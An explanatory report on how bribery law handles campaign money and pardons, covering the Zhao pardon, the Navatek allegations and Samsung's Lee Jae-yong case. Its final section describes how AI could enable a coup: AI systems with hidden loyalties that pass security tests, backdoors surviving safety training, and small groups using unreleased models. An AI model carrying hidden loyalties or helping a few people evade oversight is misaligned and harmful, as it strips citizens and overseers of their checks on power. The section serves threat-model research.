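Prosecutors brought a similar case against Senator Bob Menendez of New Jersey and Salomon Melgen, a Florida eye doctor. Melgen gave $600,000 to a super PAC that supported Democratic Senate candidates while Menendez was pressing officials over Melgen's dispute with Medicare. In 2015 a judge ruled that a super PAC donation could be a bribe, even though campaign-finance law assumes that independent spending does not corrupt. But the jury could not agree on a verdict, and in 2018 the judge acquitted both men of the charges about political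 donations because the evidence did not show an explicit bargain. Prosecutors then dropped the remaining charges.

Menendez later took gold bars, cash and a Mercedes-Benz. In 2024 a different jury convicted him of bribery, and a judge then sentenced him to 11 years in prison. Personal gifts are much easier to prosecute than political donations, since an official has no lawful reason to accept gold from a businessman.

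### The pardon of Changpeng Zhao

Zhao founded Binance in 2017 and built it into the world's largest crypto exchange. In November 2023 he pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering. Binance agreed to pay $4.3 billion, and Zhao served four months in prison in 2024.

World Liberty Financial is a crypto company that Trump and his sons launched in 2024. One of its products is a stablecoin called USD1. In May 2025 the company announced that MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, would use $2 billion of USD1 to buy a stake in Binance. The deal gave the new coin early support and credibility, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). It also brought in income, because the issuer of a stablecoin invests the dollars that buyers hand over and keeps the interest. At an interest rate of 4%, that comes to:

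$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million a year

World Liberty earns money for as long as someone holds the coins, and the Trump family's share of the company entitles it to part of that income.

That same spring, Zhao said his lawyers had applied for a pardon. At the end of May the Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuit against him and Binance. Binance hired a lobbyist with ties to Donald Trump Jr. to seek "executive relief", and paid his firm $450,000 for about a month's work. The White House announced the pardon on 23 October. One of World Liberty's tokens rose sharply within hours, far more than any other major cryptocurrency.

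#### The accusation

Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, called the pardon "a blatant example of pay-to-play corruption". A month later, House Judiciary Democrats (2025) alleged that the Trump family's crypto ventures let people who want pardons, contracts or other favours secretly enrich the president. They cited a Reuters calculation that the family made more than $800 million from selling crypto assets in the first half of 2025. Their report is a party document, and no court has tested its claims.

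#### The denial

Zhao's lawyer, Teresa Goody Guillén, called his offence a "regulatory infraction" and said that executives of big banks do not go to prison for such offences. She said that treating the MGX deal as a payment to Trump was like saying that someone who sells wheat for Swiss francs is paying off Swiss politicians. She also represents World Liberty, according to DL News, a crypto news outlet. A Fox Business opinion piece, *The former Binance CEO pardon isn't 'pay-to-play'*, made a similar case.

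The White House said that its lawyers and the Justice Department review every pardon request. Trump told CBS News that he did not know who Zhao was and had heard the prosecution was a Biden "witch hunt". If he did not know who Zhao was, he made no bargain with him in person, though a bribe can pass through go-betweens.

The comparison with Swiss francs is weak because the president's family owns part of the company that earns interest on USD1, whereas Swiss politicians do not own the franc. But the lawyer is right that using a currency is not automatically a gift to its issuer, and MGX, not Zhao, bought the coins.

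#### The elements

The official act would be easy to prove, since a pardon is a formal use of presidential power. The benefit to the Trump family is also well documented, but a prosecutor would have to show that Binance provided it on purpose, and not simply because MGX chose to pay in USD1. Bloomberg News reported in July 2025 that Binance had helped write the code for USD1, which would suggest a closer partnership. Zhao disputed the article.

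Nobody has produced evidence of a bargain. The public record consists of a deal, a request and a pardon within six months, and under the law that kind of sequence is not enough to prove bribery. Trump had other reasons to grant the pardon. He had promised during the campaign to end what the crypto industry saw as persecution. In March 2025 he pardoned the founders of BitMEX, another exchange, who had pleaded guilty to much the same offence, and nobody has pointed to a comparable deal between them and World Liberty.

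The relationship continued after the pardon. In February 2026 Zhao appeared at a World Liberty forum at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's resort, where he said that Binance wanted "to do much more business in the US", according to Bloomberg's *Binance’s Zhao Touts US Growth Bid at Trump Family Crypto Bash* (2026). This is consistent with a corrupt deal, but also with two businesses finding each other useful.

Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law that would normally apply here, forbids officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances, whether or not they have made a bargain. It covered Musk while he worked for the government, but Congress exempted the president and vice president. Trump could therefore lawfully pardon a man whose company was helping the Trump family earn money, so long as the two sides had not agreed to exchange the pardon for that help.

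The five-year time limit for bribery charges, counted from the pardon, expires in October 2030. If evidence of a bargain appeared, a new administration taking office in January 2029 would have about 21 months to bring charges, unless Trump had pardoned the people involved before leaving office.

#### Other pardons

Zhao is one of many rich people whom Trump has pardoned. In *Trump's pardons forgive financial crimes*, NBC's Auston-Babcock and Shannon (2026) counted 88 individual pardons in the first year of his second term, excluding the roughly 1,500 people convicted over the Capitol riot. More than half were for white-collar crimes. Courts had ordered the recipients to pay over $298 million in fines and restitution, $20 million more than in Trump's entire first term. By August 2026, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) put the amount that victims and the government had lost at nearly $1.7 billion.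 Their total covers seven more months and probably includes sums that NBC did not count. They also described a "cash-for-clemency underworld" of lawyers and donors who sell access to the president.

Pardons raised similar suspicions before Trump. On his last day in office in 2001, Bill Clinton pardoned Marc Rich, a fugitive oil trader. Rich's former wife had given $450,000 to Clinton's presidential library and more than $1 million to Democrats. Federal prosecutors investigated for years and charged nobody. In Zhao's case, by contrast, the money went to a business the president's family owns.

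### Who brings the cases

As with section 208, only the Justice Department can bring federal bribery charges, and it has cut back sharply on public corruption cases since January 2025. The FBI decided to disband a corruption squad in Washington, and the department planned to shrink its Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes elected officials (Associated Press report carried by OPB, 2025). In February 2025 the department's leaders ordered prosecutors to drop a corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams, so that he could help with immigration enforcement. Several prosecutors resigned instead. Judge Dale Ho ended the case permanently so that the department could not use the charges to control the mayor, and wrote that "everything here smacks of a bargain". Adams and the department denied making a bargain.

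That month Trump also paused enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids companies to bribe foreign officials, arguing that the law put American businesses at a disadvantage. Enforcement resumed in June under new guidelines that favour cases involving drug cartels, national security or harm to American competitors. The law has not changed, so a company that pays a bribe abroad today could still face charges under the next president.

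In September 2025 MSNBC and *The New York Times* reported that the Justice Department had closed an inquiry into Tom Homan, Trump's border adviser. A year earlier, hidden cameras had allegedly recorded him accepting a bag with $50,000 from undercover agents posing as businessmen seeking contracts, according to the Bangor Daily News (2025). The Spokesman-Review reported that the FBI's director and the deputy attorney general said investigators had found "no credible evidence of any criminal wrongdoing". Homan has denied taking the money. Even if the allegation is true, the law may not cover it well, because Homan held no office at the time and had not yet been selected for one.

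In 2022 prosecutors accused Julio Herrera Velutini, a billionaire Venezuelan-Italian banker, of funding the campaign of Puerto Rico's governor in return for replacing the official who regulated his bank. Under Trump, the Justice Department cut the charges to minor campaign-finance offences weeks before the trial, according to the Florida Bulldog. Trump pardoned Herrera Velutini in January 2026, before his sentencing. The banker's daughter had given $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC in late 2024. The White House said the pardon had nothing to do with the donation and that the prosecution had been political.

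Party loyalty does not explain every pardon. In December 2025 Trump pardoned Henry Cuellar, a Democratic congressman from Texas awaiting trial for bribery, and then complained of Cuellar's "lack of loyalty" for running again as a Democrat.

### The inquiry into Navatek

The nonprofit news organisation ProPublica reported in September 2026 that the FBI had been preparing a much larger investigation when Trump returned to office. Its account, reprinted in The Gilmer Mirror as *The FBI Anti-Corruption Squad Was Circling Susan Collins* (2026), relies largely on Martin Kao, former chief executive of the Hawaiian naval contractor Navatek. After pleading guilty to campaign-finance and loan fraud, Kao told agents that he had built his business by trading campaign money for federal contracts.

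Kao said that in late 2019 he met Scott Reed, who ran a super PAC supporting Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Reed asked for $500,000. Kao wanted a guarantee that Collins would secure tens of millions of dollars for Navatek, and said Reed gave him one. Kao sent $150,000 through a shell company. Two months later he emailed his executives that Collins had committed to getting them $32 million in naval contracts.

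Kao also accused two South Carolina politicians, the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and the Democratic congressman James Clyburn. According to *How Trump's FBI Purge Saved Lindsey Graham and James Clyburn* (Redden, Asher-Schapiro and colleagues, 2026), Kao claimed that Graham agreed over dinner in March 2020 to steer a $10 million contract to Navatek, and that Kao pledged money for Graham's campaign.

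Agents found company records consistent with parts of Kao's story, and by the end of 2024 they had asked to open a new bribery investigation. Then the administration forced out one of the agents who had interviewed him, and the prosecutor on the case left. The inquiry ended without charges against any member of Congress.

Collins told reporters that the report was "completely false" and "a political hit job," according to ABC News' *Collins denies allegations in corruption report* (2026). Her office said the FBI had resolved the matter in 2021. An FBI spokesman said an earlier investigation had found nothing implicating her, but did not answer questions about the later one. ABC had not confirmed ProPublica's reporting. Turton, Redden and colleagues (2026) replied in *ProPublica Debunks Susan Collins’ Claims About FBI Anti-Corruption Probe* that FBI records showed agents were still interested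 in her office in early 2025.

Kao's story is close to a textbook bribe, with a price, a contract and a promise. It would still have been hard to prove, because Kao was a convicted fraudster who wanted a shorter sentence and, by his own account, the promise came from Reed. Prosecutors would have needed evidence that Collins knew of the promise and agreed to it, and the email shows only what Kao told his colleagues. The agents were considering undercover operations because they did not yet have that evidence. The allegations dominated the campaign, and Collins lost her seat in November before investigators had finished examining them.

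### The gap between the two sets of laws

When Kavanaugh struck down the caps on party spending in June 2026, he pointed to bribery law as the remedy for actual deals. But bribery law now requires an explicit bargain when the gift is a campaign contribution, and an official act that goes beyond a meeting. For state and local officials, the agreement must also come before the act. If the official is a president, the jury may never see some of the best evidence.

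Each rule has a sensible rationale, but together the rules leave a lot uncovered. A billionaire can lawfully spend $25 million on a president's re-election, get a meeting, ask for a policy change and receive it. Without a bargain, campaign-finance law cannot stop the spending and prosecutors cannot punish the outcome. Even when there is a bargain, careful people can usually avoid leaving proof of it.

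### The case for narrow statutes

The main argument for keeping bribery law narrow is that politics consists largely of exchanges. Candidates promise policies, supporters give them money and votes, and the winners do what they promised. A law that made it a crime to be influenced by supporters would leave prosecutors to decide which politicians to charge. The liberal justices have often agreed, joining unanimous rulings in *McDonnell* and in a 2020 case that threw out convictions for closing lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor.

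Recent prosecutions strengthen this argument. In the autumn of 2025 the Justice Department charged James Comey, the former FBI director, and Letitia James, New York's attorney general, days after Trump had publicly demanded that it prosecute them. A judge threw out both cases because the prosecutor who obtained the indictments had no valid appointment. A department willing to bring such cases could do far more damage to the president's opponents with a vague bribery statute, so people who criticise it for sparing his friends have good reason not to broaden its powers.

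Fair notice is also a real concern, since nobody should have to guess whether a gift could mean ten years in prison. But that is an argument against vague crimes, not fixed donation limits, because anyone can tell whether a cheque is larger than $3,500. Rules of this kind restrict everyone equally and do not require prosecutors to guess at motives. The Court has struck down most of them on free-speech grounds, leaving prosecutors to rely on vaguer laws that are poorly suited to the purpose.

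Congress could change section 666 to cover gratuities, as Justice Kavanaugh himself wrote. It could also extend section 208 to presidents and require them to sell their businesses. An ordinary law cannot undo the limits on evidence in *Trump v. United States* or the assumption that independent spending does not corrupt, because the Court based both on the Constitution.

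## The bribery conviction of Samsung's Lee Jae-yong

South Korean courts convicted both Lee Jae-yong, who runs Samsung, and Park Geun-hye, the president he had bribed. Lee is worth more than $20 billion, and his grandfather founded the family-controlled technology group. In 2015 and 2016 Samsung spent about 8.7 billion won (some $8 million) for the benefit of a private friend of Park's, roughly a sixtieth of what Elon Musk lawfully gave in the 2026 midterms. Park lost her office and went to prison. Lee spent 560 days in custody, and a later president pardoned him.

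### The merger

Lee's father had a heart attack in May 2014 and never returned to work, so Lee had to secure control of a group in which he owned few shares. He owned about 23% of one affiliate, Cheil Industries, but no shares in another, Samsung C&T. C&T held about 4% of Samsung Electronics, which makes the group's chips and phones. Merging the two affiliates would put that stake under a company in which Lee was the largest shareholder.

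In May 2015 the companies proposed to give C&T's shareholders 0.35 of a Cheil share for each share they held. ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, thought 0.95 would be fair. Lee had 31.4 million of Cheil's 135 million shares, and C&T had 156.2 million, so his stake in the merged company would be:

At 0.35: 31.4 ÷ (135 + 0.35 × 156.2) ≈ 17%

At 0.95: 31.4 ÷ (135 + 0.95 × 156.2) ≈ 11%

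Samsung replied that Korean law bases the merger ratio on recent share prices, and a Seoul court later agreed that the companies had followed the formula.

The American hedge fund Elliott, a C&T shareholder, campaigned against the merger. The state pension fund, which held 11% of C&T, voted for it. On 17 July 2015 the merger won 69.5% of the votes cast, and it needed two-thirds. The pension fund had cast about 13.2% of the votes, so even its abstention would have defeated the merger:

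(69.5 − 13.2) ÷ (100 − 13.2) = 64.9%

The health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, had pressed the fund to support the merger, and its chief investment officer, Hong Wan-seon, had told a researcher to invent figures for the merger's benefits. An appeal court found that many members of the fund's investment committee would have voted against the merger if they had known this, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2023), which summarises the Korean judgments. Both men received prison sentences of two and a half years.

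### The horses

Park had met Lee alone in September 2014 and asked Samsung to buy good horses for promising riders. On 25 July 2015, eight days after the merger vote, she met him again and complained that Samsung was not doing it. She had in mind Chung Yoo-ra, a rider and the daughter of her friend Choi Soon-sil.

A month later Samsung Electronics signed a contract with Choi's German company to train six riders. The Supreme Court of Korea (2019) found that five of them were included only to hide whom the money was for. When Choi learned that one horse's passport listed Samsung as the owner, she lost her temper, and a Samsung executive sent word that the company would do whatever she wanted. Samsung eventually provided three horses.

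Samsung also gave 1.6 billion won to a winter sports centre linked to Choi's family and 20.4 billion won to two foundations that Park and Choi controlled.

### How Park fell

In September 2016 a newspaper reported that Samsung was paying for Chung's riding, and within days Samsung executives met Choi in Frankfurt to discuss how to hide the payments. In October the broadcaster JTBC revealed that Choi had received drafts of the president's speeches.

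Huge crowds then gathered every weekend to demand that Park leave office. *Impeachment of the President as Revolution under the Rule of Law* (Yun, 2020) reports that more than 17 million people took part, although that figure appears to count people again each time they came. Yun, a constitutional scholar, reports no violence and says the protesters wanted to give the authorities no excuse to disperse them.

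In November the National Assembly passed a law creating a special prosecutor for the scandal. Opposition parties nominated two candidates, and Park had to appoint one of them. The prosecutor had only a few months, but he could investigate without the approval of Park's justice minister. A court refused his first request to arrest Lee and granted the second on 17 February 2017.

Parliament had already impeached Park on 9 December 2016, by 234 votes out of 300. The opposition and independents held 172 seats, so at least 62 of the 128 members from Park's own party must have voted to impeach her. The vote suspended her from office immediately.

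On 10 March 2017 all eight sitting justices of the Constitutional Court voted to remove Park. They rejected three of the four main charges, including her conduct on the day the Sewol ferry sank, killing 304 people. They removed her for letting Choi interfere in government, helping Choi profit from it and hiding both. As *The Impeachment Opinion, Annotated* (TK, 2017) points out, removal did not depend on proving bribery. The justices treated the companies as victims whose property rights Park had violated. Removal also ended Park's immunity from prosecution (JURIST, *High court upholds impeachment of South Korean president*, 2017), and prosecutors arrested her three weeks later.

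### Four rulings on Lee

| Date | Who decided | Bribes counted | Result for Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Trial court | 8.9 billion won | Five years in prison |
| February 2018 | Appeal court | 3.6 billion won | Two and a half years, suspended, so he went free after 353 days |
| August 2019 | Supreme Court | Said the horses counted and the sports centre money might | Retrial |
| January 2021 | Appeal court | 8.7 billion won | Two and a half years in prison |

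The courts mostly agreed on what Samsung had paid but disagreed about which payments were bribes, because Korean law has two bribery offences. An official who takes a bribe in connection with his duties commits direct bribery, even if nobody asked him for a favour. If he has the payer give the money to someone else, the offence is third-party bribery, and Kyunghyang Shinmun explains that prosecutors must also prove an illicit request.

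The Supreme Court treated the horses as direct bribery. It held that Park and Choi had acted together, so a payment to Choi counted as a payment to Park, even if Choi kept all of it. The justices also held that Samsung had given Choi the horses once she could use and dispose of them as she liked, regardless of who owned them on paper. Three justices dissented, arguing that Park could not have used riding support for a young woman in Germany, so the payment was third-party bribery, which requires a request.

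The money for the sports centre was third-party bribery, which requires proof of a request. In 2018 the appeal court found no request, because prosecutors had not shown that there was a clearly defined plan for Lee's succession or that Park knew of one. The Supreme Court said this test was too strict. It held that a request may be implied if both sides understand that the payment is in return for the use of official power, even if nobody identifies the particular act. The justices stressed that a president has influence over taxes, licences and almost everything else a company needs. The retrial court then found that Lee had implicitly asked Park to help with his succession.

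The rule has limits. The courts did not count Samsung's largest payment, 20.4 billion won to the foundations, as a bribe, because the government had organised the collection and the other big groups had paid too. Lotte's chairman, by contrast, received a suspended sentence for a 7 billion won bribe (Associated Press (2019)). He had given the money to one of the same foundations after Park asked him for it in a private meeting.

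Lee's lawyers argued that a businessman cannot refuse a president and that Samsung was Park's victim. The 2018 judges still convicted him of bribery, but gave him a lighter sentence because of Park's pressure. Park made the first request, but people who pay under pressure can still expect something in return. Samsung's efforts to disguise the contract also suggest that it knew the payments were wrong, rather than that it was simply forced to donate.

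Letting judges infer a request makes it harder to escape punishment by saying nothing explicit, but it also makes verdicts less predictable. For example, former president Yoon Suk-yeol's trial court found that he had a tacit agreement with a political broker who gave him free opinion polls. In October 2026 an appeal court found no evidence of any agreement and acquitted him, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court acquits ex-President Yoon in free polling case* (2026).

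### Why the total mattered

Lee had paid the bribes with Samsung's money, so he was also guilty of embezzlement. Korean law sets a minimum sentence of five years for embezzling 5 billion won or more, and including the horses took the total well past that amount. Judges may suspend only sentences of three years or less, according to The Business Standard's *South Korea court ruling raises chance of Samsung heir's return to jail*.

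A judge who finds mitigating circumstances may halve the five-year minimum sentence, and a sentence that short can be suspended. The retrial judges halved it, giving Lee two and a half years, the lowest term available, but they did not suspend it. Samsung had set up an outside committee to prevent further crimes, partly because the presiding judge had encouraged it. The judges decided that the committee was not yet effective enough and sent Lee back to prison.

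Park's sentence changed several times and ended at 20 years for the corruption charges. Choi received 18 years.

### Parole and pardon

South Korean judges had often given convicted business leaders three years in prison, suspended for five. In January 2021, Daum's *Lee Jae-yong's sentence punishes illegal familial succession among chaebol firms* concluded that this "three-five rule" no longer applied, even to Samsung. (A chaebol is a family-run conglomerate.) Lee was out on parole by 13 August that year, after another 207 days in prison, having served about 61% of his sentence. The government said it had considered the state of the economy during the pandemic, and President Moon Jae-in's office hoped that Lee would help with semiconductors and vaccines.

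His sentence ended in July 2022, but the law on embezzlement barred him from working for Samsung for five more years. On 15 August Yoon, who had succeeded Moon, pardoned him along with Lotte's chairman and two other businessmen. The justice minister, Han Dong-hoon, said the four men would lead investment and create jobs. Both Yoon and Han had worked for the special prosecutor who put Lee in jail. Lee became Samsung's executive chairman that October.

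Presidents had also pardoned Lee's father, Lee Kun-hee, twice. He received a suspended sentence in 1996 for bribing President Roh Tae-woo and was pardoned in 1997. After a conviction for tax evasion, he was pardoned again in 2009 so that he could campaign for South Korea to host the Winter Olympics. The leaders of SK and Hyundai also received pardons after financial crimes.

The economic case for pardoning Lee Jae-yong had wide support. Samsung Electronics alone produced about a fifth of the country's exports, and in one poll 77% of people favoured a pardon. Supporters argued that only the head of the family could approve investments worth tens of billions of dollars. But the company made a record profit in 2017, which Lee spent mostly in jail. High memory chip prices explain much of that, and a leader's absence might do more damage over a longer period. The argument is still troubling, because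 accepting it would give the most protection to the people whose companies the country depends on most. Moon had promised to limit pardons for bribery and embezzlement, then pardoned Park in December 2021, citing her health and national unity.

### The acquittal over the merger

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Lee with manipulating share prices and accounts to push the merger through, although a citizens' panel had advised against charging him. Courts acquitted him at every stage, ending with the Supreme Court in July 2025, according to Financial News (2026). The judges accepted that the merger had legitimate business purposes and excluded some evidence because investigators had seized it unlawfully.

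The acquittal does not contradict the bribery conviction, because the merger case was about whether Lee had cheated shareholders and the bribery case was about whether he had paid for official help with his succession. No Korean court found that Lee had bought the pension fund's vote. In Park's case, an appeal court reasoned that the merger was "already resolved" when she made her demands on 25 July 2015, so the later payments could not have been for it. Lee still wanted official help with later steps, such as keeping the voting power that the merger had given him. Elliott argued that the payments had been a kind of deposit on government help since the September 2014 meeting. That is plausible, but the courts did not adopt the argument.

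Elliott sought compensation from South Korea for the minister's interference, and in September 2026 an international tribunal ordered the state to pay 153 billion won, nearly 18 times the value of the bribes, plus interest. The government accepted the ruling a month later, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea accepts int'l arbitration in favor of Elliott in Samsung merger* (2026).

### What could work in the United States

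American prosecutors could probably have charged someone over the horses, because they were personal gifts rather than campaign donations. But a charge based on general help with a succession would probably fail, because American law requires the help to concern a specific matter. *The Bribery Double Standard* (Mance and Mistree, 2022) contrasts the Supreme Court's narrow reading of domestic bribery law with the broad way the United States has prosecuted companies for bribing foreign officials. Congress could widen the domestic law, but the Court might find a vaguer law unconstitutional.

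Campaign finance is a larger difference. South Korea bans corporate political donations and limits an individual to 20 million won a year, about $15,000. A Korean billionaire who wants a president's gratitude has no legal equivalent of a $25 million gift to a super PAC, so he has to pay in secret, and the secrecy helps prosecutors prove guilt.

Evidence would be another obstacle. Park's economic secretary, An Jong-beom, kept notebooks. The Supreme Court of Korea excluded as hearsay his notes of what Park and Lee had told each other, but allowed his notes of Park's orders to him. In a case against a former American president, the 2024 immunity ruling might also exclude evidence of many such orders.

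The US Congress could create an independent prosecutor, as it did under a 1978 law that expired in 1999. The Supreme Court upheld that law in 1988 but has since strengthened the president's power to dismiss officials, so it might strike down a new one. A president could also veto the law, whereas Park accepted South Korea's while hundreds of thousands of people were protesting.

Yun contrasts Park's case with the difficulty of removing a president in the United States. Both countries require a two-thirds vote by politicians, but in South Korea that vote only starts a trial before judges. Nearly half of Park's party turned against her, while seven of the 50 Republican senators voted to convict Trump in 2021. South Korea used the procedure again in April 2025 to remove Yoon, who had declared martial law and is now serving a life sentence for insurrection.

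Presidents of South Korea and the United States can both undo a conviction, but a South Korean president can pardon an individual only after a court has sentenced him. Lee had spent 560 days in custody before his pardon. An American president can pardon someone before any charge or trial, and can also pardon a person accused of paying him, as critics say Trump did with Changpeng Zhao.

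## AI and the seizure of power by a small group

On the night of 3 December 2024 Yoon Suk-yeol, then South Korea's president, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The general in charge of the special forces testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. Within three hours 190 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later, it partly credited the vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had followed their orders half-heartedly.

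Refusing an order does not always prevent it from being carried out. In 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the Chinese government sent in the army without him. But a leader who knows that thousands of people might refuse orders has a reason to attempt less. Some researchers fear that AI could remove that reason by doing the work of soldiers, officials and company staff well enough for a few people to seize and hold a country.

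Voters defeated Musk's candidate in Texas, Californians can repeal their ban on wealth taxes, and the new Congress can question the people who ran DOGE. But a group that needed nobody's cooperation could ignore voters and legislators. This is why *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, lists a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential risk, alongside human extinction. People can learn from most disasters and rebuild, but they could not recover from either of these.

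### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson works at Forethought, a research institute, and had previously studied how quickly AI might advance, according to AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview about the paper. The argument is about future AI that outperforms people at the skills a coup needs, such as planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. It runs as follows:

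1. Every ruler depends on other people. Soldiers supply force, civil servants carry out policy, and workers produce the wealth that pays for both.
2. These people can refuse, resign, strike or leak, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing.
3. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs, and whoever controls it could decide whom it obeys.
4. One person or a very small group could then stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

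The argument depends mostly on its third step. No AI system can yet run a ministry or an army unit without people, and the paper does not claim that one can. It describes three ways the step could happen, each of which would weaken a different check on power.

**Workforces loyal to one leader.** A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that answer only to him. This would weaken the check that stopped Yoon. It would also weaken the courts, which rely on officials to carry out their rulings. The US Marshals, who enforce federal court orders, work for the Justice Department. American soldiers must disobey plainly illegal orders, but an AI system has no such duty unless somebody builds it in. Even DOGE needed officials to approve its cuts, and several prosecutors resigned in 2025 rather than drop the case against New York's mayor, whereas AI prosecutors loyal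 to the president would have dropped it.

**Hidden loyalties.** The leader of an AI company could build systems that seem to serve their buyers but secretly serve him. The paper's example is a military robot that passes its security tests and later takes part in a coup. Such loyalties would weaken legislative oversight and the tests governments run before buying equipment, because both depend on inspectors being able to tell what a system will do. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and few people would be in a position to notice.

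In February 2025 users found a crude example of a chatbot instructed to protect its owner. xAI, Musk's AI company, had told its Grok 3 chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation". The company blamed an employee and removed the line. Users could find it because it was in plain English in the chatbot's standing instructions. A loyalty that came from training would be much harder to see. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a hidden behaviour into language models and found that standard safety training failed to remove it.

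A few people could keep the strongest AI models for themselves and use them to outplan everyone else. This would weaken the checks that rival companies, journalists, regulators and foreign governments provide, because these outsiders need roughly comparable abilities, or at least need to know what they are facing.

### How it could happen inside a company

Exclusive access is the easiest of the three to picture today, because companies use their models before they sell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety group Apollo Research, call this internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. From their report one can assemble a path from ordinary business practice to a threat to the state:

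1. A company builds a model that can do much of the work of its own AI researchers, its scarcest and most expensive staff. Using the model privately is worth more than selling it, and secrecy stops competitors from learning what it can do.
2. The company restricts access, since every extra user might leak. It might let only the chief executive and a few trusted researchers use the model, or in the narrowest case the chief executive alone. Those users may have a version without the safeguards that the public gets, because safeguards often make a model less capable.
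3. The model speeds up the research that produces its successor, and the cycle repeats.
4. Outsiders notice nothing. The gains come from better software, so the company doesn't have to build data centres or buy large numbers of chips, which are the usual signs of progress.
5. The small group starts to use the model for its own ends. It might intend this from the beginning or drift into it. Executives who abuse their power normally need subordinates, who leave a paper trail and sometimes object. Here they would need only the model.
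6. The group uses the model's abilities in persuasion and hacking against the government, or the government comes to rely on the company's systems so heavily that it can no longer refuse the company anything.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the third step with some arithmetic. They take an estimate that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, and suppose that AI researchers raise this to nine. The time *t*, in years, that the company would need to make an ordinary year's progress is then:

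9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 0.5

The company would make a year's progress in six months. If it also kept each model private for six months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, it would be a year of ordinary progress ahead of anything the public had seen. The factor of nine is an illustrative assumption, and real progress might be slower because experiments need chips as well as ideas.

The last step is the most speculative, since controlling even a very rich company gives far less power than controlling a country. The earlier steps are closer to what companies already do. The path would also remove a check on company leaders, which is that employees can threaten to leave. Such a threat reversed the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, and staff could also use one against a chief executive. Stix and colleagues point out that a company could train AI workers not to strike.

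### Who controls the leading AI companies

The people who run the AI companies have the best chance of exclusive access, so it matters who could dismiss them. For example, Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public, which it filed in October 2026 and completed in November, divides control in an unusual way.

Anthropic's leaders previously had no extra votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company (Dina (2026), in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). The filing created five classes of share, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains. Three of them settle who is in charge:

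- *Class A* is what the public can buy. However many of these shares exist, together they never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.
- *Class F* is a single share that pays nothing but carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds it. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the public's vote. It disappears if fewer than three founders remain in that company for 90 days.
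- *Class T* is also a single share. It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group meant to keep the company to its public mission, and it elects a majority of the board.

Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth some $21 billion at the price on 20 November. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which gives a rough total for the whole company:

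846.8 million ÷ 0.05 ≈ 16.9 billion shares

7 × 240 million ÷ 16.9 billion ≈ 10%

The founders own about a tenth of Anthropic and can outvote everyone else. Any four of them, who together own less than 6%, can decide how the Class F share votes. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of these shares, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and all their voting power. According to the filing, public shareholders generally cannot change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

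The trust is the main limit on Anthropic's founders. It chooses four of the seven directors and the founders choose three, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying TechCrunch. When the trust appoints one particular director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, a board committee can object and put the matter to an employee vote.

The trust can lose its board majority through a vacancy. In late October one of its four seats was empty, so its directors made up half of a board of six. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that, under the rules before the share sale, the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie. The trustees pick their own successors, and in early October the agreement that governs the trust was still secret. The trust's power has no end date, though its terms can be amended.

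| Company | Who holds control | Main limit on them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of votes | A trust elects most of the board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes | No comparable body |
| Google's parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with just over half of votes together | They have to agree with each other |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Elon Musk, with most of the votes | No comparable body |
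| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the directors | Promises to two attorneys general, though nearly the same people sit on both boards |
| Microsoft | Nobody | Ordinary shareholder votes |

The figures for Meta and Alphabet come from their 2025 reports to shareholders. Control by founders has become common. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

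Founders argue that extra votes let them put safety or long-term research ahead of the next quarter's profit. This matters for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that expects to lose billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). The same votes would protect founders who abused their position. On paper, Anthropic's outside trustees are a stronger check than anything at Meta or SpaceX. But voting rights determine who can dismiss a chief executive, usually after weeks of argument, and not who can use an unreleased model in the meantime or for what purpose.

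### What the safeguards would be, and which exist

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to adopt rules against using their systems for coups, have outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest models with several groups. They want governments to limit their own use of AI, supervise the companies more closely, and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

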